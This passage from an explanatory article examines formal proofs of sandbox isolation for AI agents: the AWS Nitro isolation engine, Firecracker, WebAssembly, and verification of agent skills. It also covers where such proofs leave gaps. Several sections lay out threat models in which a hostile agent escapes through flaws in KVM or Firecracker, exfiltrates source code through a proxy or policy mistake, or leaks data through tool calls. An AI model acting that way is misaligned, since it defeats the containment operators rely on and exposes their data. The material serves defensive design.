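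In June 2026, Saidi said that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues have already published their Lean development for Signal, and seL4's code and proofs have been public for years. Anyone who doubts those results can run the proofs and read the specifications.

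## What would remain unproved in an agent's sandbox?

The isolation engine's proof would cover only one part of an agent's sandbox, even if AWS published all of it. Suppose ana's company rents a Graviton5 server and runs each of its agents there in a Firecracker microVM. The agents reach the internet through a proxy and use tokens from a hosting service.

### Which wall does AWS's proof cover?

AWS calls its rented servers instances, and they are usually virtual machines. According to Saidi, one of the Nitro System's main purposes is to isolate instances from each other and from AWS's staff. On Graviton5, the isolation engine does this, so it keeps other customers out of the memory that ana's company rents.

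Two microVMs inside the company's instance are within that boundary. AWS describes nested virtualisation as three layers: the Nitro hypervisor, the customer's hypervisor, and the customer's virtual machines. Here the customer's hypervisor is KVM. It separates one agent from the next, and AWS's proof doesn't cover it.

For now, the company probably couldn't build this arrangement anyway. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that AWS did not support nested virtualisation on Graviton, and the instance types AWS's documentation lists for it all have Intel processors. The usual alternative is a bare-metal instance, a physical server without AWS's hypervisor, where the company's own KVM alone would have to separate the microVMs.

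AWS's managed microVMs don't clearly benefit from the proof either. For Lambda MicroVMs, AWS attributes the isolation between sessions to Firecracker, whose website describes it as "KVM-based isolation".

Nitro Sandboxes are more promising because each one is a guest of the Nitro hypervisor. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* describes an older feature that seems to work similarly. In Nitro Enclaves, a program in the customer's virtual machine sends a request to an emulated device, and the Nitro hypervisor starts a second virtual machine outside the first. Saidi calls the isolation engine the only component that mediates access to customer data. If so, the engine should also enforce the boundary between two Nitro Sandboxes on a Graviton5 server.

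That is an inference, not a guarantee from AWS. Saidi described the proof five months before Nitro Sandboxes appeared. Mulligan and the 2026 conference summary by Becker, Chong and colleagues also describe the proof for virtual machines in general, and don't mention sandboxes that take memory from a running parent. Vaughan-Nichols recommends trusting Nitro Sandboxes because Nitro has been in production for nearly a decade, which is an argument from experience. An operator who wants to rely on the proof for Nitro Sandboxes should ask AWS which hypercalls the sandboxes use and whether it has verified those calls.

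### The sandbox, part by part

This table uses the three-layer arrangement, because it contains every part that an operator might have to trust.

| Part | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Assumed correct | Makers' testing and AWS's review |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Partly proved | Proof of the core hypercalls, but not yet of device management or the virtual interrupt controller |
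| Rest of the Nitro Hypervisor | Audited | AWS's testing; the engine limits what it can reach |
| Linux kernel in the instance | Audited | Review, fuzzing and wide use |
| KVM | Audited | The same; the version with a proof is a research system |
| Firecracker | Partly checked | Kani, a tool that checks selected functions |
| Network proxy | Audited | The vendor's tests and reviews |
| Token service | Audited | Proofs for macaroons cover the cryptography, not the service's code |
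| Policy | Judged by people | Tools can check it against a rule that someone has chosen |

The rows that matter depend on the attacker. Another AWS customer who wants to read ana's source code from the server's memory has to get past the isolation engine or exploit the hardware. A hostile agent in the next microVM needs only a flaw in KVM, Firecracker or the instance's kernel. Ana's own agent already has the code and needs only a mistake in the proxy or the policy to send it out. Most of the failures Anthropic described were of this last kind or involved programs outside the sandbox.

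### How a correct proof can leave a gap

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that came with proofs. None of the bugs were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

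A proof about a hypervisor also holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are true. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in the XuanTie C910 processor. Some of the processor's instructions bypassed address translation, so an ordinary program could read and change any of the computer's memory. Arm has disclosed a flaw in some of its processors, CVE-2025-0647, that can leave old address translations in place after software has ordered their removal. In the four-page example, this would let guest 1 keep reading page 3 after the hypervisor had given it to guest 2.

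Compilers have bugs too. In 2023, the developers of Cranelift, which translates WebAssembly programs into machine code, fixed a bug that let those programs read and write memory outside their sandbox (CVE-2023-26489). A proof about the original WebAssembly code could not have revealed this bug. AWS's proof relies on the Rust compiler, which hasn't been fully proved correct either.

Many formal models of isolation leave out time. A guest that can't read its neighbour's memory can still measure how long its own memory accesses take, which may depend on what the neighbour has left in a shared cache. For *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of measurements of two such timing channels on seL4, whose developers had already proved confidentiality. They found that defences which had worked well on older processors were weaker on newer ones.

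Side-channel attacks have also worked in commercial clouds. In 2025, researchers at VU Amsterdam used old flaws in Intel processors to recover a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. On AWS, they could read some of the hypervisor's data but no data from other guests. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, described a design technique meant to limit what an attacker can learn even after misusing the hypervisor.

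AWS's published summaries of its confidentiality theorem describe an observer who monitors the system's actions, but don't mention how long those actions take. AWS deals with timing mainly through the system's design, which prevents customers from sharing a core's private caches at the same time. AWS says it also designs against kinds of attack that aren't yet practical. These measures separate one customer's instance from another's, but two agents inside the company's instance may take turns on the same core unless the company assigns them to different cores.

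A proof can also be correct but leave out a feature that matters for security. Researchers had proved that WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi networks, used a secure method for agreeing on a key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that devices could be made to reinstall a key they were already using, which let an attacker within radio range decrypt some of their traffic. The earlier proof was correct, but its model did not include the step where a device installs the key. AWS has at least published which of the isolation engine's functions its proof still omits, so operators know what to ask about.

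Finally, the specification may permit the harm, as when Cowork's list of approved domains allowed uploads to a stranger's account. Some tools can test a policy against a general rule. AWS's Zelkova, for example, translates access policies into logic and can prove that a policy gives nobody outside the company access to a storage folder. But someone still has to think of the rule, and nobody at Anthropic had thought to forbid uploads to other customers' accounts.

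### Why nobody has verified the whole of Linux

The effort in earlier projects gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Project | Lines of code | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 20 | 2.3 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 2 | 0.5 |

Linux passed 40 million lines in early 2025. At these rates, proving all of it would take between 21,000 and 92,000 person-years. Any one computer uses a small part of that code, but proving a kernel built from only a million lines would still take about 500 to 2,300 person-years.

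The actual effort could be greater, because it may not grow in proportion to size. Matichuk and colleagues (2015) found that the length of the seL4 proofs grew roughly with the square of the size of the statements they proved. Linux is also harder to divide into parts, because its drivers and filesystems run with full kernel privileges in the same memory. A proof about one part therefore has to rule out interference from all the others. The kernel has no complete specification, and its developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes.

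According to Amazon Science, the isolation engine's proof is comparable in scale to seL4's. In the 17 years between the two proofs, projects have therefore made verification practical by reducing the code that needs a proof. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call their version "microverification" in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*.

This approach suits a cloud better than a laptop. Under SeKVM, an agent that took over the host's Linux kernel couldn't read the other guests' private memory, but it could read the host's own files, which on a laptop include ana's SSH key.

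### What Kani checks in Firecracker

Firecracker is small enough for its developers to check parts of it with Kani, a tool for Rust. They write a short test, and Kani checks it for every possible input value instead of particular ones.

When a guest writes to its disk, for example, Firecracker has to check that the data lies within the guest's memory. Suppose the guest supplies a 64-bit address and a 32-bit length:

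```
end = address + length
if end > memory_size:
    return error
```

If the address is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum can wrap around to a small number and pass the check. Testing all 2^96 combinations of address and length would take a computer about 2.5 trillion years at a billion per second. Kani instead translates the code and the property into a logical formula, and a solver either finds inputs that break the property or proves that none exist.

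Kani has to limit how many times each loop runs, and by default it reports a failure if a loop could exceed that limit. A successful check therefore covers every input the test allows. The result applies only to the functions the test calls and the properties it checks, and it depends on any simplified stand-ins for other code being accurate. Kani also doesn't explore how threads might interfere with each other, so by itself it would not find a mistake that appears only when the guest changes a request while Firecracker is checking it.

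AWS's *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) describes checks on both the Firecracker code that limits each guest's disk and network traffic and the code that reads requests from the guest's virtual devices. Kani found a rounding error that let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. It also helped find a mistake that let a guest crash its own Firecracker process. These are useful results for code that reads hostile input, but they don't prove that Firecracker confines its guest. Mulligan reports that AWS also uses Kani on the isolation engine, alongside the full proof.

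### Verified filters and WebAssembly

Firecracker relies on seccomp filters to limit the damage if a guest takes it over. Linux usually translates these filters into machine code to run them faster, and an error in the translation could make a filter allow a system call it should block.

Wang, Lazar and colleagues (2014) built Jitk, a translator for such filters. They proved in the Coq proof assistant that, for every filter and every input, the machine code reaches the same decision as the original. They also proved that each filter finishes and uses a limited amount of memory, but Jitk remained a research system.

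In *Specification and Verification in the Field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) describe Jitterbug, a tool for checking the translators that Linux uses, one instruction at a time. It helped them find 16 previously unknown bugs in five of these translators. They also wrote a new translator for 32-bit RISC-V processors, and the Linux developers accepted it. Jitterbug doesn't check the earlier step in which the kernel converts seccomp filters from an older format.

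WebAssembly confines a program without relying on page tables. A compiler gives the program its own block of memory, adds checks where needed to keep every access inside that block, and lets the program call only the outside functions it has been given. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output always stays within these limits. The proof doesn't show that the compiled program gives the right answers, which isolation doesn't require.

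The outside functions can still have bugs, such as opening files outside the permitted directory. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues (2023) verified a set of these functions in *WaVe*, proving that they access only the program's own memory and the files and network addresses that its policy allows. The host's kernel still carries out the resulting system calls, so it remains in the trusted computing base.

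This could work well when an agent runs a small tool that converts a file or performs a calculation. It is a poor fit for ana's test suite, which may start other programs and load libraries compiled for Linux.

### Proofs about an agent's skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, often with scripts that the agent can run. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed on one marketplace, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026). Two projects from 2026 try to prove that a skill stays within the permissions it declares.

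Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, examines a skill without running it and estimates the most access it could have to each resource: none, read, write or admin. Bhardwaj proves that a skill the analysis reports as safe cannot exceed its declared permissions "within the modelled domain". The model includes a "perfect sandbox assumption", so the proof assumes that the sandbox boundary holds, which may be what an operator most wants proved.

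Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms and scored 96.15% overall, which means it missed 20 of the malicious skills. A sound proof about permissions doesn't prevent such misses, because a malicious skill can do its damage with permissions it declares. Bhardwaj also reports that tracking data through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

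Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, separates a skill's scripts from the model that uses them. Metere doesn't try to verify the model and assumes that it may make any request at all. The proposal combines three checks:

- An analyser works out every kind of effect that the scripts could have and compares the list with the declared permissions.
- The agent runtime rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared permission.
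- A solver searches all sequences of tool calls up to a fixed length for a violation. With 10 permissions and 8 calls, there are 11^8 sequences, or about 214 million.

The guarantee holds only if the runtime intercepts every tool call before it takes effect and the analyser sees all the code. If a skill's script runs `pytest` on whatever project ana has open, the effects depend on files outside the skill. A sound analyser would have to conclude that the script could do anything, so the skill would fail the check unless it declared every permission.

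Metere also calculates how much a hostile model could leak through each tool call. With 10 permissions, a call can have 11 outcomes (one of the permissions, or a refusal), which gives log2(11), or about 3.5 bits. This figure counts only which permission the call uses, but a permitted upload could contain ana's whole project. Declared permissions can deny a skill all network access, but if they allow it, the 3.5-bit limit doesn't apply to the data the skill sends.

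### Do AI-written proofs change the cost?

The person-year figures for seL4 and SeKVM date from when people wrote most of each proof by hand. The 2026 proofs for Signal's library and for 123 open-source libraries show that AI agents can now write millions of lines of proof, which removes much of the labour behind those figures. Proofs should also become easier to maintain, because agents can repair them when the code changes.

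People still have to decide what the software should do. The Asterinas project wrote about three lines of specification for each line of code. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, so at that ratio it would need 150,000 lines of specification, nearly six times as much as people had to review for Signal. At 1,000 lines a day, one reviewer would need 150 working days to read it. Reading a specification for all 40 million lines of Linux, at the same ratio and pace, would take more than 500 years.

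These estimates may be too high. Much of a specification describes functions inside the system, and nobody needs to read those parts if the final theorem is a short statement about isolation that a proof assistant has checked. Reviewers could then concentrate on that statement and on the models of the processor and devices. This now looks feasible for Firecracker, or for the part of KVM that controls guests' memory, although the published AI-written proofs concern libraries, which are simpler in this respect. For Linux, even a short statement such as "this process cannot read that file" depends on mounts, namespaces, user IDs, Linux capabilities and the rules of AppArmor or Landlock, and people would have to check the definition of each.

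An AI agent also can't prove that faulty code is correct. Syzbot is still finding bugs in Linux, and someone would have to fix any that affect isolation before the proof could succeed.
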